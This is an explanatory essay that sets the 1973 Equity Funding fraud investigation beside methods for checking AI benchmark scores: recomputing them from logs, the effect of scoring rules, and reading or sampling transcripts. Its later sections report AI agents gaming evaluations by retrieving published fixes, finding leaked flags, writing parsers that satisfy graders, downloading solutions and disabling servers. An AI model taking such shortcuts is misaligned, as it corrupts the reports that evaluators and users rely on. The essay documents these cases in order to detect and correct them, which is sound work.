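Illinois acted faster, sending examiners to Equity Funding's headquarters without notice on Monday 12 March. They claimed to be there for a routine three-yearly examination. A California examiner joined them on 16 March. Levin knew from his years at the Illinois department that companies usually got notice, so he became suspicious. On the weekend of 24 and 25 March, some employees tried to mix the false policies with the genuine ones in the records so that investigators would struggle to tell how many were false.

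By 30 March the examiners had found no false policies. They were working in the company's offices from its files, and its staff had long practice producing a file for any policy a visitor picked.

Dirks meanwhile tried to test the story from outside the company. On 12 March he described it to the Boston Company Institutional Investors, whose clients owned a large amount of Equity Funding stock. Its managers telephoned reinsurers and other insurers to ask whether such a fraud was possible. One reinsurer said its system was foolproof, and another described an arrangement that relied heavily on trust. Three of the managers later testified that they had put the chance of a significant fraud at no more than 5% to 10%. The calls could not settle much, because a reinsurer's opinion on whether somebody could invent policies could not show whether anyone had.

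Dirks flew to Los Angeles on the night of 19 March. Markun found that by the 23rd Dirks had talked to one current employee and six people who had worked for or with the company. Patrick Hopper, a former vice-president, had no first-hand knowledge of the fraud, but his rough study of branch offices' sales suggested that the company greatly overstated its total sales. Frank Majerus, the insurer's former controller, said he had helped prepare false ledgers and thought he was going to jail. Don Goff, who still worked there, understood that there had been 11,000 false policies in 1970, 45,000 in 1971 and 55,000 in 1972.

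Several of these witnesses had worked together and exchanged stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent accounts would be. Majerus is the most persuasive because he was incriminating himself.

### Why the Wall Street Journal held back

Dirks also wanted the Wall Street Journal to investigate. On 21 March he spent at least two hours going through his notes with William Blundell, the head of its Los Angeles bureau. Blundell declined to write the story. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, he did not believe that such a massive fraud could go undetected, and he feared that printing damaging hearsay might be libellous.

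The worry about libel was sensible, because Blundell had no false policy to show, only the word of a few employees, most of them former, against the company's flat denials. His other reason was weaker because it was circular. Outsiders took the clean audits as evidence against the allegation, but the allegation was that the company had deceived its auditors. Goldblum and Levin made the same argument when Dirks confronted them, saying regulators could not have missed such a fraud.

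Blundell made his own checks, and on Friday 23 March he telephoned the SEC. The agency's staff later credited him with giving them their first significant information about the fraud. The Journal published a front-page story on 2 April, based largely on what Dirks had gathered.

Dirks also went to the auditors, Seidman & Seidman. On 24 March he let a senior partner copy his notes, hoping that the firm would hold back its report on the 1972 accounts. Two days later he heard that the firm had given copies to Equity Funding's top managers, which makes Secrist's worries about confidentiality look reasonable.

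### Trading stops

SEC officials met Blundell on 26 March. The same day they telephoned Haskins & Sells, the insurer's former auditor, and had three conversations that produced nothing to support the rumours. One of the firm's partners had spent about seven hours discussing the allegations with Dirks two evenings before, though the partner had said he knew of no fraud. On 27 March the SEC began questioning Dirks, Hopper and Majerus.

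By then the share price had fallen from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks, and investors who had heard from Dirks were among the sellers. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March, and the SEC suspended it from the next morning. SEC staff could not yet tell whether this was a massive fraud or a "bear raid", in which traders spread rumours to profit from a falling price. They could suspend trading without knowing which it was, because investors could not judge what the shares were worth in either case.

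The SEC also asked the company's top executives for sworn denials. Goldblum had denied the rumours in a press release, but on 29 March his lawyer announced that he would not sign an affidavit. The request took the SEC almost no effort and the refusal was revealing, although an innocent executive might have received the same legal advice. On 30 March a lawyer for the company's main bank passed on information that a high official at Equity Funding had given the bank, which indicated a massive fraud.

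That day the SEC urged California to seize the life insurer to preserve its records. Larry Baker, the second-ranking official in the state's insurance department, seized it that evening, though his department had only stories as evidence. "At that point, we had not found one fake policy," he said later.

### A bank visit and 35 telephone calls

On the same Friday afternoon, Illinois examiners found hard evidence in Chicago. They visited American National Bank and Trust, which supposedly held $24.6 million of the insurer's bonds, and found that the bonds had never been there. The auditors had asked about the bonds by letter, but their letter had gone to the conspirators' rented office instead of the bank.

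The other decisive check was by telephone. On Thursday night, employees of the life insurer had given Seidman & Seidman tips about the fraud. The firm's accountants then called people listed in suspicious blocks of policies and reached 35. Only six confirmed that they had the policies in the records. Robertson reported that the accountants presented this result to Equity Funding's board on Sunday 1 April, at the meeting where Goldblum, Levin and Lowell resigned.

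An innocent explanation is unlikely when only six of the 35 people confirmed their policies. Even if one in four genuine policyholders had forgotten about a policy, only about nine of the 35 would have failed to confirm, but 29 did. The survey could not show how many of the insurer's policies were false, because the accountants had deliberately chosen suspicious blocks. It also left out anyone they could not reach by telephone, including customers who were wholly invented.

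Both checks used sources outside the company, and they succeeded within days, whereas 18 days of work in the company's offices had failed. For the calls, the accountants still relied on inside information to know where to look. Similarly, if an outside hosting company's records showed no requests matching a few suspicious runs, that would be strong evidence of false entries in an AI evaluation log.

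### Did confirmation take two years?

By its own account, Touche Ross had to find out which policies were false. A judge appointed the firm as auditor on 2 April 1973, the day after the board heard about the telephone survey, so the existence of false policies was hardly in doubt. This account differs from the common claim that the firm needed two years to confirm that the policies were false.

State examiners and the company's computer staff had already tried to split the policy file into genuine and false policies, using the secret codes and information from former participants in the fraud. Grosman and his colleagues did not want to rely on this split, because the informants were suspect and somebody might have changed the codes in the last days. They decided to seek confirmation of every policy. Planning and preparing the requests took about a month, and the follow-up took another two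 or three, with about eight people on the job.

The results showed that the first split had been substantially accurate. Grosman conceded that checking every policy might seem unnecessary in hindsight. But the company also needed a reliable list to know whom to bill and which death claims to pay. He was surprised that many people with valid policies did not answer despite the publicity, which meant that a failure to answer did not prove a policy was false.

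The ledger showed about $108 million of customers' loans on 5 April 1973, but the detailed computer file added up to only $43 million. The auditors could not simply write off the difference, because the file might have been incomplete. After much more work, they established that it contained all the valid loans. Grosman considered this uncertainty about missing records the most significant problem of the audit.

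Outsiders were also slow to help. Banks took months to verify documents. Other parties feared lawsuits or had become opponents in the bankruptcy case, and the auditors had no power to make them answer. Most of the senior finance staff had gone, so often nobody could explain a transaction. At its peak, the work involved as many as 70 people.

Rough figures were available months before the audit ended. By August 1973 Robertson had reported a figure for the false insurance close to the final one and estimated the group's false assets at about $110 million. Touche Ross completed its audit in early February 1974, and the results appeared on 22 February in a report by the bankrupt company's court-appointed trustee. According to the AICPA, the $143.4 million of false or inflated assets and the trustee's $42.1 million of other adjustments reduced the company's net assets by $185.5 million.

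The rebuilt balance sheet still had many more open questions than a normal one. For example, nobody had yet worked out how much the company owed claimants. Touche Ross issued its report anyway, because settling that amount might have taken another year and a half.

The trustee's report of 31 October 1974 dealt with the fraud itself, including how the conspirators had set up the false bank address in Chicago. Touche Ross supplied much of the financial information. Grosman wrote that the firm worked on the fraud investigation over two years, mostly after the audit. The two-year claim probably comes from his account.

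| Task | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Proving that there was a fraud | 25 days from Secrist's lunch with Dirks to the board's hearing of the telephone survey |
| Confirming which policies were real | Three to four months |
| Measuring the false assets and rebuilding the balance sheet | Ten months from Touche Ross's appointment |
| Investigating how the fraud worked | Almost 19 months from the bankruptcy to the trustee's October 1974 report; Touche Ross's own part was spread over two years |
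| Reorganising the company | 32 months from the bankruptcy to court approval, and about three years to completion |

The last row is based on a court decision and Grosman's report. In *Matter of Equity Funding Corp. of America* (U.S. District Court, C.D. California, 1975), the judge approved the reorganisation plan on 8 December 1975. Grosman reports that the company completed it the following spring. The new company kept the New Jersey and Washington State insurers, which had not been involved in the fraud.

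Someone who only wanted to know whether to trust the published accounts could have found out in the first month. Most of that month went to inquiries that could not answer that question.

### What happened to Dirks

Neither Dirks nor his firm owned or traded Equity Funding shares, but he told investors what he was learning as he investigated. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. In 1976 the SEC began proceedings against Dirks and the five advisers. It ruled in 1981 that people who knowingly receive confidential company information from an insider must either publish it or refrain from trading. It also ruled that Dirks had broken the law by passing such information to people who then sold. Because he had helped to expose the fraud, the SEC only censured him, a formal reprimand.

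An appeals court upheld the decision, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three on 1 July 1983. The majority held that merely having inside information does not oblige a person to stay out of the market. That duty comes from a relationship of trust with the shareholders, like the one a company officer has. An outsider who receives inside information takes on the duty only if the insider broke it by sharing the information and the outsider knew or should have known that.

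Whether an insider broke his duty to the shareholders depends largely on whether he gained personally. He might receive money or a valuable boost to his reputation, or make a gift to a friend who will trade. Secrist and the other employees had gained nothing and wanted to expose the fraud. They had not broken their duty, so Dirks took on no duty from them.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the three dissenters, objected that shareholders are hurt just as much when the insider has a good motive. He concluded that Secrist had wanted Dirks's clients to sell so that the price would collapse and the authorities would have to react. The clients had shifted their losses to buyers who did not know about the fraud. Blackmun noted that the Boston Company had given Dirks's firm business worth about $25,000 in commissions. He also called Dirks's efforts to inform anyone except clients "feeble, at best".

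The majority thought that without Dirks the fraud might have gone undetected for longer. This is plausible, but it could also have been exposed in other ways. The Illinois examiners came because of Secrist's visit to the New York department, and they might well have gone to the Chicago bank without Dirks's help. But Dirks had found the former employees who testified to the SEC, and his warnings contributed to the fall in price that led to the trading halt.

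Investors who bought the stock before the halt bore the losses. On 26 March, the day before the halt, Dirks told the chairman of one investment firm, John W. Bristol & Co., that he would sell if he were in the chairman's position. The firm sold a block of about 457,000 shares that morning for roughly $8 million. Salomon Brothers, the broker that bought the block, later refused to take delivery, but some 20,000 of the shares still reached other buyers through the clearing system.

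## Recomputing a published score from its log

Frank West found a $10 million shortfall in Equity Funding's loan list by adding up a few sample pages. An outsider with an evaluation log can check an AI developer's score with similar arithmetic, using a computer to cover every entry. This checks only whether the score follows from the log. Somebody could still have forged the log or left out other runs, and some recorded successes may not deserve to count.

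### Five steps

The outsider first fixes the list of tasks. It should come from the people who maintain the benchmark (a shared set of tasks for comparing models), because a list drawn from the log would lack any task missing from the log. The list should also match the version of the benchmark that was used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gives scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, for only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI adds that Anthropic had earlier used modified tasks and modified grading for the same benchmark.

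Next, the outsider matches each task to its entries in the log. Each task should have the planned number of attempts, and no entry should appear twice. A repeated success would inflate the score, much as repeated loans inflated Equity Funding's list.

The third step is to run the grader again on each stored output and compare the new grade with the recorded one. If the grader is a program, the two should match every time, but they can match and still be wrong, because a faulty grader repeats its mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a grader that searched a model's text for answers in an expected format. On one test it could extract only 44% of the answers, and it marked the other 56% as wrong. The score alone would not have revealed this, so a sample of the failed answers is worth reading.

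If the grader is a language model, its grades can change when it grades the same work again. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark on which a model graded every submission four times. The four grades agreed on 90% of the individual criteria. A different grading model, running in different software, passed 12 of 30 submissions on research integrity, while the original had passed 6. The outsider therefore needs the grader's original replies and the exact version of the model that wrote them.

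The last two steps are to apply the developer's stated rules for repeats, failures and exclusions, and to average the grades.

The recomputed score should match the published score exactly, apart from rounding, because the same stored grades and the same rule always give the same average. Even a difference of one task needs an explanation, including when it falls within the score's confidence interval, because that interval describes uncertainty about how the model would do on other, similar tasks. In an example from the AAIMES Network, a model that solves 83 of 100 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, but recomputing its score from the log should still give 83%.

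### How the rules change the score

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark of 500 tasks three times. The model solves 340 tasks in the first run, 330 in the second and 350 in the third, and it solves 410 tasks at least once. In the first run, it fails 140 tasks, and the other 20 attempts crash before producing an answer.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First run, counting crashes as failures | 340 ÷ 500 | 68.0% |
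| First run, dropping the crashed tasks | 340 ÷ 480 | 70.8% |
| First run, repeating the crashed tasks and solving 5 of them | 345 ÷ 500 | 69.0% |
| Average of the three runs | 1,020 ÷ 1,500 | 68.0% |
| Best of the three runs | 350 ÷ 500 | 70.0% |
| Counting a task if any attempt solved it | 410 ÷ 500 | 82.0% |

A developer who publishes 82.0% hasn't made anything up. But if a competitor's model scored 75% with one attempt per task, a reader who doesn't know the scoring rules will probably pick the wrong model.

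Dropping crashed tasks is fair if crashes happen at random. In that case, about 14 of the 20 crashed tasks should succeed when rerun, the same share as among the other 480. Only 5 do in the example, which suggests that most of the crashes happened on hard tasks, perhaps long ones that ran out of memory.

OpenAI's launch report describes ExploitBench, an internal test (June–August 2026) that measures whether a model can turn 20 recent flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed the published figure from 5.5% to 11.5% after the launch, then said it was looking into changing it back.

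A score can sometimes show part of how it was calculated. One pass-or-fail attempt at each of 20 tasks can only give a multiple of 5%, so Sol's two scores and Astra's 39.0% must come from repeated attempts or partial credit. All three would fit ten attempts per task (11, 23 and 78 successes out of 200), but OpenAI's note on the test doesn't give the number of attempts. Psychologists use a similar check, the GRIM test, to find averages that are impossible with the stated number of participants.

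Developers can also choose which setting's score to publish. OpenAI wrote of its results, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort," where effort means how much reasoning the model does. One of these results is for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a model has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, gives scores from 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort levels in the harness that suited Astra best. The highest effort level gave 98.6%, and OpenAI published the 99.9% from a lower one.

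Taking the highest of several results tends to inflate the score through luck. If the six levels were equally good and each result had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the six would be about 1.3 points too high on average.

### What the outsider needs

To redo the average, the outsider needs only the task list, the grades and the rule. The other records in the table show which model and set-up the score belongs to, and let the outsider redo the grading.

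| Record | What it is for | What OpenAI's launch report has |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and version | Fixes how many tasks should count | Names, often with version numbers; only names for several internal tests |
| Prompts | Show what the model had to do | The text of one extra instruction, for a coding test |
| Harness code | Shows the model's tools, memory and limits | A note that the ARC-AGI-3 harness "changes two settings", without naming them |
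| Grader | Lets the outsider redo the grades | The grading model for one health test |
| Model identifier | Fixes which model answered | A note that Anthropic's scores on two tests belong to a version with fewer safeguards |
| Sampling settings | Fix randomness and effort | The "maximum at any effort" rule, without the level for each score |
| Attempts per task | Separate one try from best of several | Scores for one attempt and for four, on one security test |
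| Exclusions and failures | Show what the average leaves out | Three tests without Anthropic's Fable models, which refused most questions |
| Task-by-task results | Supply the grades to average | None |

The model identifier can be hard to establish. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Mythos for approved organisations and Fable with extra safeguards. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. R&D World (2026) explains that a safety filter sometimes switched Fable's task to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had the same problem and couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. The log therefore has to name the model for every call. Anthropic kept the two names in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

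### What developers publish

OpenAI's footnotes are fairly detailed, but nobody can recompute a score from them. They also did little to prevent a misleading comparison. OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra's harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, while Sol ran in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model has only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, still far above Sol's score. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. Logs of both runs could confirm the scores, but the comparison would still be misleading.

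The magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of a competing model, Fable 5.1, on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. This is true, but OpenAI's reply doesn't identify the run that produced each figure. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

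Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the detailed report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, includes a dated list of corrections. One from June 2026, made two days after publication, changes the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test from "max" to "high". According to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), the card's coding scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort unless otherwise noted. An average is less affected by a lucky trial than the highest score is. But Anthropic took its competitors' figures from their own reports instead of running the tests itself, so differences in method could still distort comparisons between the models.

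Evaluation Cards, a public database in which Reuel and colleagues joined test results from 30 organisations to descriptions of the benchmarks and models, shows how common the gaps are. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, test and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty. Yet a turn limit can halve a score, as it may have done for Sol. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation filled in.

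These omissions make disagreements hard to resolve. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. An empty field doesn't prove that a developer failed to keep the record. *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the database, tells reporters to read a blank as "not reported".

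*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and pay. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so an evaluator who openly reported having no outside review could get full marks for that item.

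### Benchmarks with open records

A few benchmarks publish far more. Into the Unknown, the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, asks AI agents to write follow-ups to recent science papers. Its makers released all four sets of grades and the complete working folder for each of the 135 submissions, including the code, result files and finished paper. For some agents they also released the full transcript. An outsider can recompute the final verdicts from the grades and look up the evidence the grader cited for each one.

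ARC Prize publishes its testing code and a table of scores and costs for every effort level, and its analysis cites individual frames from replays of Astra's games. But the headline scores come from a semi-private set of games, and even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that Astra carries from one step to the next in the harness that produced the 99.9% score. The games are deterministic, meaning the same moves always lead to the same result, so someone with the games and the list of moves could still replay them and recompute the score without the model or its reasoning.

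For other benchmarks, Every Eval Ever, the shared format and public collection of results by Batzner and colleagues, can store task-by-task records as well as totals. Its software can convert logs from Inspect and two other common evaluation tools, so developers could publish such records without first designing a format.

### Numbers taken from the wrong run

Even when the files are complete, a published number may come from a different run than the one it is said to describe. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happened in papers from the Into the Unknown benchmark. Its grading model had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity, and commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication.

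The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and compared them by hand with the agents' result files. They set aside 45 numbers that weren't results, such as settings.

| Finding | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Matched the right result | 158 |
| Matched a result for something else | 47 |
| Matched nothing in the files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place. In the final test sample, roughly three in ten numbers lacked proper support. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. Others reported one run's result as the average of several.

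Searching the files for the published number is a poor check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, and it would work poorly for an AI developer's score too. A developer that runs the same benchmark at six effort levels in two harnesses has twelve scores on file, and some may be nearly the same. The outsider should first have the developer name the run, then compute its score.

To automate the check, the researchers wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on each matching value in the files. It calculates

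score = *s* / √(*c* × *t*)

where *s* is the number of words that the two have in common, *c* the number of different words around the claim, and *t* the number of different words in both together. If the claim has five words and shares three with a label of four, then *t* is 6 and the score is 3/√30, or 0.55. The program then repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and no false value does as well.

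For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the published figure. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a setting, with a match score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

Of the 85 hand-checked numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were right. But it could certify only about 23% of all the numbers in the papers. In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify also had proper support, so anyone who treated a failed check as proof of a false number would be wrong more often than right.

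A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the well-supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. When both accepted a number, it was well supported in 51 of 52 cases. It would be sensible to accept those numbers and have people check the rest.

The exact rates may not carry over to other work. The study covers one benchmark, and the two people who labelled the numbers were among its authors. The files also can't show whether an agent picked a wrong number deliberately. But a developer could prevent most of these errors by having software copy each score from a named run into the report, instead of letting a person or an agent retype it.

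### The case for withholding logs

The usual reasons for not publishing full logs are that they could leak test questions or contain dangerous content. Even releasing a few questions may be unsafe, because developers could use them to generate similar practice questions. The AAIMES Network therefore thinks evaluators should withhold a large share of the questions.

The dangerous content can include successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which would give attackers a set of instructions.

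Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A transcript can reveal how a developer's harness works, and TNW points out that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell harnesses as products. Competitors could train their own models on the recorded reasoning. OpenAI published only an abridged version of Astra's reasoning even for two mathematical proofs it was publicizing.

These are good reasons to keep some material off a public website, but they don't justify keeping the logs from everyone. Trusted bodies could see more than the public, and Staufer and colleagues suggest blacking out sensitive passages, as is done in other published documents.

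Recomputation also divides fairly well into public and restricted parts. For the invented benchmark, a developer could publish a table listing a code number for each of the 500 tasks, the grade for each attempt, and any crashes or exclusions. Anyone could then redo the average under any of the six rules without seeing the questions, answers or reasoning. Only the regrading requires the model's outputs and the correct answers, and a trusted body could do that in private. Because 1,500 grades are much easier to invent than as many transcripts, that body would also have to compare the public table with the full log.

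## Reading transcripts when there are too many to read

An outsider can recompute a score exactly and still get a misleading number, because the calculation uses the recorded grades without checking how the model got its answers. Suppose the model that solved 340 of 500 tasks found 30 of the answers online. The recomputed score would still be 68%, although the model worked out the answers to only 62% of the tasks. The transcripts would show this, but a large evaluation produces too many for anyone to read.

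### Passes that should not count

Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that a pass no longer measures the skill. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule.

In what CAISI calls solution contamination, the model finds information that gives the answer away. Tests built from real software bugs are prone to this because someone has usually published the fix. Evaluators can also leak an answer. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by writing a parser that only returns the expected answers.

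A task can also be broken, which often makes a model look worse than it is. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Their repairs became version 2.1 and raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means the same order), so the old scores were still fair for comparing agents, even though they measured ability poorly.

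*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a public AI agent ranking run from Princeton University. On three of its benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of these attempts would have failed anyway, but the researchers could not tell how many.

Even when a model passes a working task without cheating, the pass may mean less than it seems to. The evaluator METR paid the maintainers of open-source software to review repairs written by five AI models, along with the original human ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that many of the AI repairs that passed the benchmark would not be accepted into the projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) A reviewer checking transcripts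 for cheating would find nothing wrong with most such repairs, and only someone who knows the project would see the problem.

### What CAISI found in its own records

CAISI went back through transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Software flagged the suspicious ones, and people confirmed every case in which a shortcut had produced a pass. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real past bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they must attack a server through a known security flaw; CAISI used its own version of this benchmark.

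| Benchmark | How the model got the pass | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Disabled the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once. OpenAI's o4-mini had five passes that merely satisfied the tests, and its o3 had two that came from looking up later code. Counting these as failures would lower o4-mini's score by 1.0 percentage point and o3's by 0.4, and leave the other three scores unchanged. Counting such passes as failures on CVE-Bench would lower the average score by 4.8 points. That test had only 15 tasks, and several models had found the same loopholes in a few of them.

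CAISI treats its rates as lower bounds, because the software may have missed cases. Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common. For example, every model in its Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess succeeded.

Hamin and Edelman published these results in December 2025, and newer models are better at finding answers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had an AI agent audit 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another test built from real repairs. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the model had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successes. Cursor then blocked internet access, except to sites for installing software, and removed the code's later history. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

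If an outsider had counted the retrieved repairs as failures, Opus 4.8's score would have dropped to about 32%. The second run suggests the model could have produced most of those repairs without looking them up. So transcripts can show a score is unsound, but finding the correct score usually takes another run.

Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent, and Cursor has its own coding benchmark to promote. But the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell even more in the second run, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The exact rates also depend on the instructions, as models tried more shortcuts when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

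### Scores corrected from released transcripts

Outsiders have corrected scores in this way. The developer IQuest Lab published a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1, along with the transcripts. People who read them noticed that the model had looked through the code's history, which included the later repairs. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review, reports that the lab had used an outdated copy of the test environment. The lab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The correction moved the model from ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2%, to just behind it.

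This was more likely an honest mistake, since a lab that wanted to hide the problem would hardly have released the evidence. Other evaluators close this loophole in advance. For instance, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch deletes all history after the date of the original fault report and blocks network access.

Users also went back through the transcripts of earlier submissions in SWE-bench's public archive to see how much the same loophole had affected the rankings, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

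Terminal-Bench's organisers have changed their rules after users made similar discoveries. Their *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company's agent had sometimes downloaded the solution before starting work, and the organisers changed the grades of those attempts to 0. Submitters must now supply a transcript for every pass. An AI judge checks all the transcripts, and submitters can dispute its findings.

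Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton spent about $1,000 testing models on TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, with the agent that the benchmark's makers supplied. An automated review of the transcripts then showed that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test itself, and the team threw out every result from that agent. A single transcript could have been enough to find this fault in the set-up, because the agent loaded the same examples each time, but the reader would have had to recognise them.

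### How much there is to read

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) analyses 9,374 transcripts from SWE-bench's archive, produced by 19 agents that each attempted up to 500 tasks. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of 21,730 attempts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of exchanges with language models, or about 115,000 per attempt. In a single evaluation, Dubois and colleagues ran 400 Cybench attempts under a limit that allowed up to a billion tokens in total.

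At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the average Princeton attempt comes to 86,000 words, about the length of a novel. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 60 years to read all the attempts.

This estimate probably overstates the work. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so the same text counts many times. If an agent makes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 20,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 210,000. If the Princeton logs repeat text at a similar rate, a person who skipped the repeats would still need about six years to read them.

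Equity Funding had more records than this, with roughly 99,000 life insurance policies on its books, about 64,000 of them false. But checking a policy takes only one question if the policyholder can be found, and Touche Ross asked about all of them in a few months. No outside party can confirm by letter whether an agent really solved a task. Somebody has to read the transcript, which may run to a hundred steps, and understand the task well enough to recognise a shortcut.

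### How many records to sample

Sampling reduces the reading. As in an audit, if a share *p* of the records is bad, *n* random draws miss all the bad ones with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fraction *p* of the records is bad, a reader must randomly draw at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) records to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad one.

| Share of bad records | Draws for a 95% chance of including one |
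|---|---|
| 65% (Equity Funding's policies) | 3 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At Equity Funding, five random policies would all have been genuine with probability (35,000/99,000)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.6%.

The formula slightly overestimates how many records to read from a short list, because a reader doesn't draw the same record twice. Suppose 10 of 500 results are bad. The first draw misses with probability 490/500, the second with probability 489/499, and so on. The probability that every draw misses is the product of these, which falls below 5% at 129 draws, whereas the formula gives 149.

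CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating. In two of its 2,490 SWE-bench transcripts, o3 had looked up later code to get a pass. A person would have had to read about 1,930 transcripts at random, more than three-quarters of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the two.

If 299 randomly chosen transcripts are all clean, the reader can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the transcripts are bad, and bad passes that rare can't raise the score by more than about a percentage point. A few hundred transcripts are therefore enough to check most headline scores, but not to find out whether a model ever attacks the computer that grades it, because one such attempt could matter a great deal. No sample from a log can reveal runs that the developer left out of it.

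These sums also assume that the reader recognises every bad record. If the reader recognises one only with probability *q*, the chance of missing them all becomes

(1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of records are bad and a reader recognises half of the bad ones they see, they need to read 598 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, compared with 299 if they recognised every bad record. A reader who can't recognise any will miss them all, however large the sample.

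Equity Funding's auditors were close to that last case. Their sample of 2,000 loans was far larger than the arithmetic required, but the conspirators arranged the replies that could have caused trouble. Five replies from randomly chosen policyholders, obtained independently of the company, would probably have exposed the false policies.

### Having software read everything

Software can read every transcript, which removes the sampling problem. Its usefulness then depends on how many bad records it detects and how many good ones it flags by mistake.

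The simplest method is to search for words. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four grades, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to try.

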